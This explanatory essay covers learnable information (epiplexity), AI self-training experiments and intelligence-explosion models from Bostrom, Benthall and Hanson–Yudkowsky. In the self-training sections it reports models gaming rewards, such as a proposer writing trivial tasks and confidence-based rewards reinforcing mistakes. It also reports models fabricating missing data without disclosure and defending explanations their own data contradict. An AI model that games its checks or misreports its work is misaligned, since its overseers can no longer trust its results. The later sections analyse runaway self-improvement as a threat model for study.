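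Real coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is very short. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer with a practical amount of computing time, the output of a secure random-number generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. If they do, a deterministic program can produce what counts as new information for a limited observer, although in this case the information is only noise.

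Their proof that high epiplexity exists is weaker, because it shows only that epiplexity can grow as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very little structure. The evidence that computation can create a lot of learnable structure is therefore mainly experimental.

Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's loss measures how badly it predicts the data, in bits per token (a token is a small unit such as a character). The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve over training and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the area is half a million bits. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

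This estimate, the area under the curve, relies on a heuristic argument and isn't a strict bound. A more rigorous method trains a second network, the "student", on data that the first generates, and adds up the differences between their predictions during training. This gives an explicit procedure for reconstructing the student, but takes two to ten times as long. The area under the curve is usually several times larger than the rigorous estimate, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly. With both methods, the researchers looked for the model size and amount of training that gave the lowest total within the computing budget.

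### Simple rules that produce structure

The researchers tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on rows of 64 cells to predict each row's state 48 steps later. They tried 30 combinations of width and depth, and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of output for each of three rules.

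| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Levels off quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. If the two ends of the row join up, the row after 48 steps is the original moved 48 places to the right, so there is little to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways, and the networks learned more of them when given more computing power. All three rules are eight bits long and take the same number of steps to run, but only rule 54 produced much learnable structure.

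In another experiment, the networks had to learn to do something that the program generating the data never did. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. To predict the result, the network had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it had already seen. The networks reached the best possible loss, but the computing power needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the epiplexity rose too. Finzi and colleagues compared this to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the murderer first but the reader has to infer who it is from the clues.

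More computing power can also reduce the structure that a network learns. For 64 steps of rule 54, the researchers compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out 16 rows along the way, one every four steps. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks apparently learned more about the moving patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly and no longer needed the patterns.

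### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

Searching every line of play is a similarly short solution to chess, but it takes too long to use. An observer with unlimited time would find little structure in perfect chess, but AlphaZero has to learn which positions are promising. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation produced the information in AlphaZero's network. This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because AlphaZero learned consequences of the rules rather than hidden facts.

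They didn't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, so this explanation relies on an analogy with the cellular automata. They did run an experiment on human chess games from Lichess, training some networks on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but the reverse requires a better understanding of the board. With enough computing power, the harder order gave higher epiplexity. After some further training, the networks that had learned from it were about as good as the others at chess puzzles, and much better at judging which side was ahead.

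A closed system can still learn in this way, even though it already contains the rules that generate its data. AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the beginning and still had a lot to learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner has the simulator's code. But having the code makes learning unnecessary only if the learner also has time to run it for as long as the problem requires.

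Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner could acquire, not whether that structure is useful. A network that learns all about the moving patterns of rule 54 may be no better at designing its successor. Any fixed dataset also limits how much structure a learner can acquire, even with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues calculated this limit for text, using a published formula that relates a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. By their calculation, doubling the text raises the limit by about 64 per cent.

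AlphaZero can always generate more training data by playing another game. It can learn from each game without outside help, because the rules of chess determine who won. A language model can also keep generating text, but no comparable rule determines which of its sentences are true.

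## What self-training experiments show about outside signals

An interpreter, the software that runs a computer program, works much like the rules of chess. It determines what the program prints, regardless of what a language model predicted. A model can therefore write its own programming exercises and still have its solutions checked by running them. Experiments with such models help test the information claim because the researchers control which parts of the training come from the model and which come from external signals.

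### One round of self-play

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained language models without any exercises from people. Each round has five steps:

1. The model proposes a task by writing a short program and an input for it. Its prompt shows some of its earlier tasks and asks for something different.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. If there is no error, the output becomes the correct answer.
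3. The model attempts the task several times, without being able to run the program.
4. The interpreter checks the answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs half a point and one in the wrong format costs a full point.
5. The model also earns a reward for the proposal. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the next round begins.

The reward for proposing a task is 1 minus the share of attempts that solved it, or zero if none did. If the model solves a task in two of eight attempts, the proposal earns 0.75. This favours tasks that are hard but not impossible.

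Suppose the program triples a number and adds one. The model may have to predict the output for the input 5, which is 16, or find an input that gives 16. In a third kind of task, it sees several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

The trained models averaged 1.8 points higher across coding and mathematics than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Although every exercise was about code, the mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

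The model wrote the exercises, but the interpreter's feedback and the rules of Python came from outside it. The researchers also chose the reward formula, and the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing before the first round. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues point out that a model draws on this same pretrained knowledge whether it is proposing tasks, solving them or judging answers. New facts can enter the loop if the model bases its tasks on outside documents or uses a tool such as a search engine.

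### Training a model to imitate itself

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training each new model on text from the previous one, without an interpreter, can make models lose the rarer parts of the original data. This is called model collapse. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026), Zenil argues mathematically that such a loop doesn't lead to improvement.

Let Q be the current model's probability distribution over texts, and R its successor's. Standard training looks for the R that minimises

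H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the current model's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the current model.

A successor trained on a limited number of samples tends to be worse than a copy of its predecessor. Zenil measures diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation learns only from N samples of the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. A model that gives ten answers with equal probability starts with a diversity of 0.9. With 100 samples per generation, its expected diversity after 500 generations is about 0.006. An answer missing from one generation's samples can never return, so eventually only one answer survives, by chance.

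This argument assumes that each generation discards all earlier data and that nothing favours better answers over worse ones. It also treats training as copying frequencies, and Zenil says that the formula doesn't describe neural networks in general. In experiments, models can collapse when new synthetic data replace the old data, but keeping the old data can prevent this. Even so, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a result that a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping.

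Zenil's January 2026 version made the stronger claim that collapse was inevitable if the share of real data shrank towards zero. Chen and colleagues cite this claim in their survey of self-improvement research. A later version of Zenil's paper shows that it is wrong even in a simple model, where each generation's distribution is a mixture of the real one and its predecessor's. If the share of real data is a half in the first generation, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only 1 per cent of the original error remains after 99 generations. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error never goes away. The outcome depends on the total influence of the real data over time. The calculation leaves out sampling noise, which stays under control only if the number of samples grows fast enough to make up for the shrinking share of real data.

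The argument doesn't apply to self-play under fixed rules, as in chess, because the model doesn't decide who won. Likewise, a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is. Zenil concludes that improvement needs an independent criterion for selecting results, rather than a particular share of human text. A large collection of human writing may correct very few of the model's errors if the model already knows what is in it.

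Schaul's position paper on "boundless Socratic learning" sounds much more optimistic. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it has enough capacity, broad enough experience, and feedback that is informative and suits the goal. This is compatible with Zenil's argument, because a loop of pure imitation has no such feedback.

### Why a reliable judge is not enough

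An independent judge, such as the one in Absolute Zero, doesn't guarantee steady progress. Liu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if the data the model generates contain more and more learnable structure, which they measured as epiplexity.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, three models proposed tasks, and learners with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them. The stronger proposers produced tasks with more learnable structure. As the learners got bigger, the amount of structure they could extract first rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues think the biggest learners had started to memorise the data instead of finding patterns. If so, a bigger model would need different tasks, not just more of the same ones.

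They then ran Absolute Zero's training method on a model with 3 billion parameters for nine iterations.

| Task | Solving reward, first to ninth iteration | Learnable structure, lowest to highest (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | −0.30 to −0.15 | 76 to 474 |
| Find an input | 0.15 to 0.94 | 49 to 183 |
| Predict the output | −0.04 to 0.32 | 45 to 160 |

The solving rewards rose overall for every kind of task, but the learnable structure fluctuated without a steady trend. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop can be failing even while the reward rises. A model's reward can increase because its tasks have become easier, and they report that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged. On the tasks that required finding an input, the proposing reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46 while the solving reward approached its maximum.

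The swings may partly come from the measurement, though. For the program-writing tasks, all nine estimates are close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits. The method uses whichever pass through the training data gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the data could change which pass is used and make the estimate jump. The experiment also didn't test the remedies that Liu and colleagues propose, which are to keep the proposer and judge at pace with the solver, let the model's capacity grow, and have the system seek out new information. The results are better evidence that the loop is unstable than that these changes would fix it.

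*Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on two places where a signal can act. A gate controls which proposed tasks enter the training data, and a reward controls what the model learns from them. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward tested, even one based only on whether the model's answers agreed with each other. Without the gate, none of those rewards kept training stable.

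Giving the proposer access to correct answers could even speed up the collapse when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself. The proposer then concentrated the training on clean tasks, which gave the solver the quickest route to answers that were consistent for the wrong reasons. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter checks answers and also filters out programs that don't run before the model trains on them. This filter can't keep the tasks interesting, because trivial programs also run.

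Training can also fail when both the tasks and the reward are sound. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which models learned to write code from a reliable pass-or-fail signal. The share of problems they solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Lin tried two standard precautions, which penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier state, but they didn't prevent the collapse.

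### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system can also improve without retraining its language model, by changing the software around it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, including its own code. Their system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and tests the results.

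In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, suggests a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then takes a set of programming tests. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Versions that score lower than their parents are also kept, provided they meet these conditions, because a later change may build on them.

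After 80 iterations, the system's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system had added better editing tools, ways to handle long contexts and a form of peer review.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents didn't help them make further improvements. The other had no archive, and each change built on the latest agent. The full system did better than both. The first comparison is evidence of a recursive effect, because the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

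The external signal came from tests that people had written. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the system couldn't change its own rules for choosing agents or maintaining the archive. The experiment also relied on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is better at modifying itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, but much less so for a system whose main task is medicine or law.

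A system that keeps every change that raises its test score may fit the tests rather than get better. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied this risk mathematically in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. In one of their examples, an agent uses a polynomial to separate data points into two classes, and raises its degree whenever that improves the fit. A polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite set of points perfectly, including errors in their labels, and still be useless for classifying new points.

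Wang and colleagues proved that the usual guarantees of learning still hold after an agent modifies itself only if the combined capacity of all the models it might turn itself into is limited. Capacity is roughly the number of data points a family of models can fit, whatever their labels. They suggest accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of data. This makes the information claim precise, because an agent with a fixed amount of data can't keep making itself more flexible and still be sure of learning.

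The theorem assumes that all the data come independently from one fixed source. It concerns what can be guaranteed rather than what usually happens, so an agent without a guarantee may still improve. Zhang and colleagues found that the features their system discovered also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks, so the system had learned more than how to pass one set of tests.

### Stronger and weaker judges

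Chen and colleagues found that, across all the kinds of self-improvement they surveyed, the systems with the most convincing gains tend to have the most reliable judges. They also ranked the possible signals from strongest to weakest.

| Signal | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Works only for formally stated problems |
| Execution feedback | Software tests | A faulty program can pass |
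| Learned judge | Model trained to score answers | Makes its own mistakes, which a system can exploit |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's own confidence | Easiest to game |

Chen and colleagues present this as a qualitative pattern that they haven't measured. A single annotator classified the papers, and Chen and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer subjects such as code and mathematics because the answers are easy to check. Self-training's success in these subjects may therefore be partly due to the amount of work done on them.

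Some experiments in the survey test the effect of an external signal more directly. In one called Mirror Loop, models from three companies went through ten rounds of criticising and revising their own answers. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single check against an outside source in the third round led them to add more new information again.

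Similarly, in a study of literary translation by nine models, revision improved the style and fluency of drafts much more consistently than it improved their accuracy. When a model's reward is based on its own confidence in an answer, training can also reinforce its most confident mistakes.

Yet some models improve without an outside judge. One method adjusts how randomly a model chooses words, excludes unlikely ones, and then trains the model on the code it writes. Another has a model check its own solutions to questions without known answers, then trains it on the solutions that pass. This improved results in mathematics, science and coding.

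Such results don't contradict Zenil's calculation. In both methods, the new model imitates only a selected part of the old model's output. The selection may bring out abilities the model already had but didn't use reliably, much as a closed system can work out more of what follows from its existing knowledge. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how far such gains can go.

### From proofs to experiments

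Mathematics is the best case for a system that learns from its own attempts. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so a system can try as many ideas as its computing power allows without accepting an invalid proof. AI systems settled several long-standing mathematical problems in autumn 2026.

FunSearch, an earlier system that Chen and colleagues describe, shows that an automatic check can help a great deal even without a complete proof. A language model wrote programs, an evaluator scored their results, and the model used the best programs as the starting point for new ones. The system found improved bounds for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three are in a line (lines may wrap around the edges). Finding a large set is hard, but a computer can check one by testing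 every group of three points.

These results came from deduction, as AlphaZero's progress at chess did, so they aren't evidence against the information claim. They don't show that a system could do as well on problems that require new observations. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't be used to judge which theorems are worth proving.

Engineering problems can be almost as favourable if results can be measured quickly and cheaply. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, found faster ways to multiply matrices and better schedules for data centres, and Google used the results in its AI infrastructure. By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe feedback in robotics as expensive, noisy and slow. A simulator can replace some trials, but it can't reveal effects that its designers left out.

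A further difficulty in science is that it may not be clear in advance what to measure. Zenil notes that a system investigating an unfamiliar process may have to choose the variables, build the instruments and work out which apparent patterns are measurement errors. In that case, it is designing the tests used to evaluate it. In some experiments with simulated physics, AI agents reached the correct answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. Scoring only the answers would have rewarded these agents despite their faulty explanations.

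AI systems may also cover up a missing observation. In a test of scientific integrity that Chen and colleagues report, seven leading models faced tasks where the honest response was to admit failure. They did not admit it 34.2 per cent of the time. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made up substitutes and differed only in whether they disclosed this. Removing the pressure to finish made undisclosed fabrication much less common, but the models still invented data.

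AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. The experiments run on computers and benchmarks can score the results, but training a model takes time and the scores can mislead. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. It changed the training data and methods, launched the runs and decided which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000.

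The system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while its external results stayed the same. It then began to count a high internal score as evidence against a change. It could make this correction only because it had external results to compare with the internal score.

Choosing what to work on is harder to check. When twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions, they tended to overestimate how sound the proposals were. Even a perfect assessment of soundness wouldn't establish whether a question was worth asking. A-Evolve-Training didn't face that problem, because people had already chosen its objective and the range of methods it could try.

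## Optimisation power as design effort, and resistance to improvement

A system such as A-Evolve-Training can work on a model for weeks, but the result also depends on how hard that model is to improve. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined the two factors in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom's "optimisation power" is design effort, weighted by its quality. It includes work by the system itself, by the project developing it, and by the rest of the world when that work is useful, such as designing faster chips. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The rate of progress equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.

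### Effort is an input and bits describe a result

Yudkowsky's measure can't replace design effort in this equation. Suppose two equally skilled teams find the same improvement to a program, and only one random change in a million would be as good. The first team takes a week and the second takes a year. Both results score about 20 bits, because the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* depends only on how improbable the outcome was. But the second team put in about fifty times as much design effort.

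Bostrom gave no unit for effort. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that his definition is empty because he defined effort only by its relation to recalcitrance and the rate of progress. Bostrom himself said the equation is "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure its terms. He added that anyone who knows the effort and the rate of improvement can calculate the recalcitrance.

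Suppose a laboratory's model gains ten points on a test in each of two years. If the laboratory spends 100 researcher-years in the first year and 200 in the second, recalcitrance has doubled, from 10 researcher-years per point to 20. But if the researchers in the second year are only half as good on average, the quality-weighted effort is the same in both years and recalcitrance hasn't changed. Unless we can judge the quality of the work independently of its results, we can't tell these cases apart, and the equation can be made to fit any history.

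### Three kinds of growth

Suppose now that all the effort comes from the system itself and is proportional to its intelligence, I. We can write the effort as cI and the recalcitrance as rI^β, where c and r are constants and β determines how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. Then

dI/dt = cI / (rI^β) = (c/r) I^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, (c/r) I^(−β). It falls as intelligence rises if β is positive, stays the same if β is zero, and rises if β is negative. Starting from I = 1, the solution is

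- I^β = 1 + β(c/r)t, if β is not zero
- I = e^((c/r)t), if β is zero.

Let c/r be 0.1 per year, so that growth always starts at 10 per cent a year.

- **β = 1.** Recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence and cancels the growing effort. The system gains 0.1 every year, so its first three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years.
- **β = 0.** Recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential, with a doubling every 6.9 years.
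- **β = −1.** Recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. These times add up to 10 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite intelligence.

| β | Years to reach 10 times the starting level | Years to reach 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 612 |
| 0 | 23 | 69 |
| −1 | 9 | 9.99 |

When β is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential, but the system still gains more each year than the year before. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) leaves open whether an advanced self-improving system would progress faster than a new one, since the advanced system is more capable but the new one has more easy gains left. The answer can depend on whether we measure absolute or percentage gains. When β is 0.5, for example, the advanced system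 gains more in absolute terms but less in percentage terms.

The exponent determines the shape of the growth curve but not how fast growth happens. If growth started at 10 per cent a day instead of 10 per cent a year, even the system with β = 1 would reach ten times its starting level in three months. By contrast, CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that a savings account paying 1 per cent interest grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich.

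Bostrom's equation doesn't give a value for β, and β need not stay constant. He compared the problem to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. The value of β, like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, depends on how we measure intelligence. Economists try to estimate such exponents from elasticities, which relate research output to its inputs.

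### What a finite-time infinity means

Bostrom illustrated an accelerating takeoff with a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months while people supply constant effort. He chose this rate to match the historical pace of improvement in chips and software combined. For constant effort to produce such growth, recalcitrance has to fall in inverse proportion to intelligence (β = −1).

At first the system contributes almost nothing to its own improvement, but eventually it reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, where its effort matches everyone else's. Total effort has doubled by then, so the next doubling in capacity takes 7.5 months instead of 18. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, capacity becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom expected physical limits to intervene before that.

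A constant rate of doubling is no evidence for a negative β unless we know how effort changed, and we cannot assume that it stayed constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips, has required more and more labour and capital. If effort also doubled every 18 months, this progress implies constant recalcitrance. If effort grew faster than that, recalcitrance must have been rising.

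The formula cI also overstates the feedback before the crossover. If a system supplies 1 per cent of the effort to improve it, doubling its ability raises the total effort by only 1 per cent. Progress can still be fast if people are working hard on the system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* therefore warns that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-sustaining feedback. It uses the term "frontier hardening" for the modern counterpart of rising recalcitrance.

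For intelligence to become infinite in a finite time, as the formula predicts, improvements must also take effect ever more quickly. Take the system with β = −1 again, but suppose a slow environment limits it to one improvement a year, because each new version needs a year of training and testing. The system adds 0.1 × I² to its intelligence at the end of each year. After ten years its intelligence is about 6 instead of infinite. Its intelligence never becomes infinite, since it can make only finitely many improvements in any finite period, but it passes 16,000 after 15 years and 26 million after 16. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this holds in general. Unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero fast enough, intelligence can grow faster than exponentially but can't become infinite in a finite time.

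According to the same paper, probably no one working on these models expects a literal infinity. The models may still describe part of the rise better than an exponential does. But measurements over a limited range can't show where the growth will end, because returns beyond that range may be quite different.

### Why Bostrom expected low recalcitrance

Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high for most ways of making people and organisations more intelligent. Diet and education already show diminishing returns, and he estimated that the vast effort to make organisations work better raises humanity's total capacity by no more than a couple of per cent a year. He thought machines might be much easier to improve once they reached human level, and considered their algorithms, content and hardware separately.

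Progress in algorithms might depend on a single missing insight. If everything else were ready, finding it could take an AI from below human level to far above it. Bostrom also imagined an AI that has both specialised techniques and a general ability to reason, and uses whichever gives the better answer. Its general reasoning could improve for years without affecting its results, then overtake the specialised techniques and suddenly raise its overall performance. He added that people may overlook progress below human level because every such system seems stupid to them.

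Bostrom used "content" to mean what a system knows. An AI that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at the speed of a computer, might master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. As for hardware, a project could buy more computers and run more copies of its software. For a million dollars, a program that ran on one PC could have thousands of times as much computing power. Bostrom called such unused reserves of content and hardware "overhangs".

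Commenters on the reading guide *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* doubted that these reserves would still be unused. One asked why an AI that could read at great speed wouldn't have read most of the internet while learning to read. Language models support this doubt, since they learned from an enormous amount of online text long before they could do useful research. Developers also already train them on very large computers, so a leading laboratory can't easily multiply its hardware by a thousand.

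Another comment called the overhangs one-off events. In the equation, a thousand times more hardware may raise a system's intelligence once, but it doesn't change β. If β is positive, growth slows again from the new level. The jump could still matter a great deal if it carried the system past the crossover.

The same reading group found the argument about algorithms weak. The example of the two subsystems and the point about stupid-seeming machines explain how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason to expect it to be low. A missing insight could hold back any project, but breakthroughs that transform one on this scale seem rare. One participant suggested that an AI below human level might not understand what it reads at all, and so could not use the available content, but conceded that the sudden gain in understanding would itself need explaining.

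Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff relied on growing optimisation power as well as low recalcitrance. He expected an AI near human level to attract money and researchers, and after the crossover its own work would add to the effort, much as Yudkowsky argued that an AI would reinvest its gains in further improvement. A fast takeoff might then happen even if recalcitrance rose slightly. A commenter objected that many projects attract more effort but still contribute far less to their own improvement than the rest of the world does. Bostrom thought a takeoff was more likely to take days, months or a few years than decades, but he didn't rule out decades.

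### Benthall's model of prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adopted Bostrom's equation but argued that an AI would find it hard to reduce recalcitrance by changing itself. He began with a case in which effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (mI + n)

where a, b, m and n are positive constants. As I grows, b and n matter less and less, so the rate approaches a/m. The system ends up gaining a fixed amount per year, as it does when β is 1. Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance. In fact Bostrom had discussed it, but he expected other factors to outweigh it.

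To find out whether recalcitrance really would rise, Benthall looked at one ability, prediction. He assumed that getting more intelligent in any domain partly means getting better at predicting it. If a system can't improve its predictions by itself, he reasoned, it can't cause an intelligence explosion by itself. He modelled prediction with Bayes' theorem:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where

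- P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data.
- P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.
- P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses.
- P(H | D) is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times out of four, and an agent considers both equally likely. After two heads, the probability that the coin is biased is 9/13, or about 69 per cent. Benthall listed four ways an agent could do better: calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start with a better prior or get better data.

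| Factor | Limit | Recalcitrance to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | What the hardware allows | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite from the start |
| Data | None | Unknown |

An agent that has calculated 9/13 correctly gains nothing from calculating it again, and a faster calculation gives the same answer. Starting with a 90 per cent probability that the coin is biased would raise the result to about 95 per cent. That helps if the coin is biased, but Benthall argued that the agent can't know this in advance. By his definition, the prior contains only what the agent hasn't learned from data. The only remaining way to improve the estimate is to observe more tosses, which requires interacting with the coin.

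Benthall concluded that a self-improving predictor would mainly need better data and faster hardware. Both depend on the environment, so the recalcitrance (resistance to improvement) in Bostrom's equation does too, at least in part. If data and hardware become harder to obtain as the system improves, recalcitrance rises and growth slows.

### Ways around the limit

The weakest part of the argument is the step from a limit on accuracy and speed to the conclusion that progress will be slow. Readers made this objection on LessWrong, where Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper*. One replied that Benthall had shown only that improvement through better algorithms must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes. That limit could lie far above human intelligence. Another calculated that the argument works only if recalcitrance rises at least linearly with intelligence over the relevant range (β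 is at least 1). Benthall gave no evidence for such a steep rise.

The coin example has only two hypotheses, which also makes a perfect calculation look easier than it is. A system that diagnoses illness might have to consider 40 conditions that a patient may or may not have, which makes about 1.1 trillion combinations. Every extra condition doubles that number. Real systems have to approximate, and a better approximation can improve their predictions without any new data. A commenter on *Don’t Fear the Reaper* similarly argued that if reasoning were only repeated use of Bayes' theorem, people would differ in intelligence only because of their speed and data.

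An agent can partly escape this limit by learning better priors. Suppose it has records of a thousand coins from the same mint and finds that most are biased. It can use that finding as its prior for the next coin. Benthall could reply that the improvement came from data, which is true by his definition. But if the agent already had the records and had never analysed them, it could improve its expectations without another observation, as a closed system can learn from data it already holds.

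An agent that can act on its environment can also seek out better data. Suppose one of 1,024 components is faulty, and a test can show whether any chosen group contains it. Testing the components one at a time could take 1,023 tests, but testing half of the remaining components each time takes only ten. At one test a week, the agent finishes in ten weeks instead of almost twenty years. Intelligence can therefore lower the recalcitrance of data, which Benthall left unknown. But thinking faster doesn't shorten a week-long test, and no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because each yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit of information.

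One commenter thought that limiting access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but that an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process in a reasonable time. Another suggested that shared data might explain why humans are so much more intelligent than chimpanzees despite having similar brains, since humans can learn from the discoveries of their contemporaries and ancestors. This explanation supports Benthall's emphasis on data, but it also suggests that a new source of data can produce a very large gain.

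Benthall acknowledged that acquiring hardware removes the fixed limit on speed. An AI could design more efficient chips or earn money to rent computers. Whether this leads to accelerating growth depends on how quickly the extra hardware pays for more hardware, which the Bayesian model cannot settle. A critic of the idea of a hardware overhang noted that projects such as AlphaGo and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, used state-of-the-art machines during development. An advanced AI may therefore have to wait for somebody to build new machines instead of taking over idle ones.

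Benthall subtitled his paper *Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument*, but acknowledged in it that his case was "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion. He thought regulators who control computing hardware and data storage might matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. One reader objected that restrictions tight enough to prevent a dangerous AI would also affect online games and ordinary company IT departments, and that no government could impose them on the rest of the world.

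## The case for a fast takeoff and the classic objections

Benthall's critics replied that self-improvement might stop only far above human intelligence, so the important question was how quickly improvement gets harder before that point. Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway rise in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would probably far surpass everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but thought the gains would spread through the whole economy.

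### Reinvesting intelligence

Human brains have had the same basic design since before farming. Discoveries have made other discoveries easier, and writing and science have improved how people think, but nobody has used a discovery to redesign the brain. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own code could redesign the part of itself that does the thinking, so past growth would be a poor guide to its progress.

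Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the total paid rises in a straight line, reaching $30 after three years. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially. In symbols, reinvestment replaces y = mt with dy/dt = my. Unchanging human brains already produce roughly exponential growth in technology, so he expected a different curve once that technology also improved the brain.

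He thought this kind of feedback would almost always either die out or explode. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can make itself faster by compiling its own code, but only once, by perhaps 50 per cent. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules for finding rules and then stalled. For an AI to improve steadily at a pace that people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

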